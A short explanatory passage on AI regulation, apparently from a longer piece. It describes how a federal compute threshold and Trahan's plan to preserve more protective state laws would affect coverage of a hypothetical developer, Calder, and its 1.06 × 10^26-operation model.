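Trahan's decision to preserve more protective state laws would still affect coverage. Under the July text, if the official raised the federal threshold to 5 × 10^26 operations, Calder's 1.06 × 10^26 model would lose its federal duties, and the states might be unable to replace them. Under her plan, California could presumably keep its threshold at 10^26 or lower it to 3 × 10^25, since a law that covers more developers seems more protective. Calder would then have to watch for changes in Washington and in every state where it did business.
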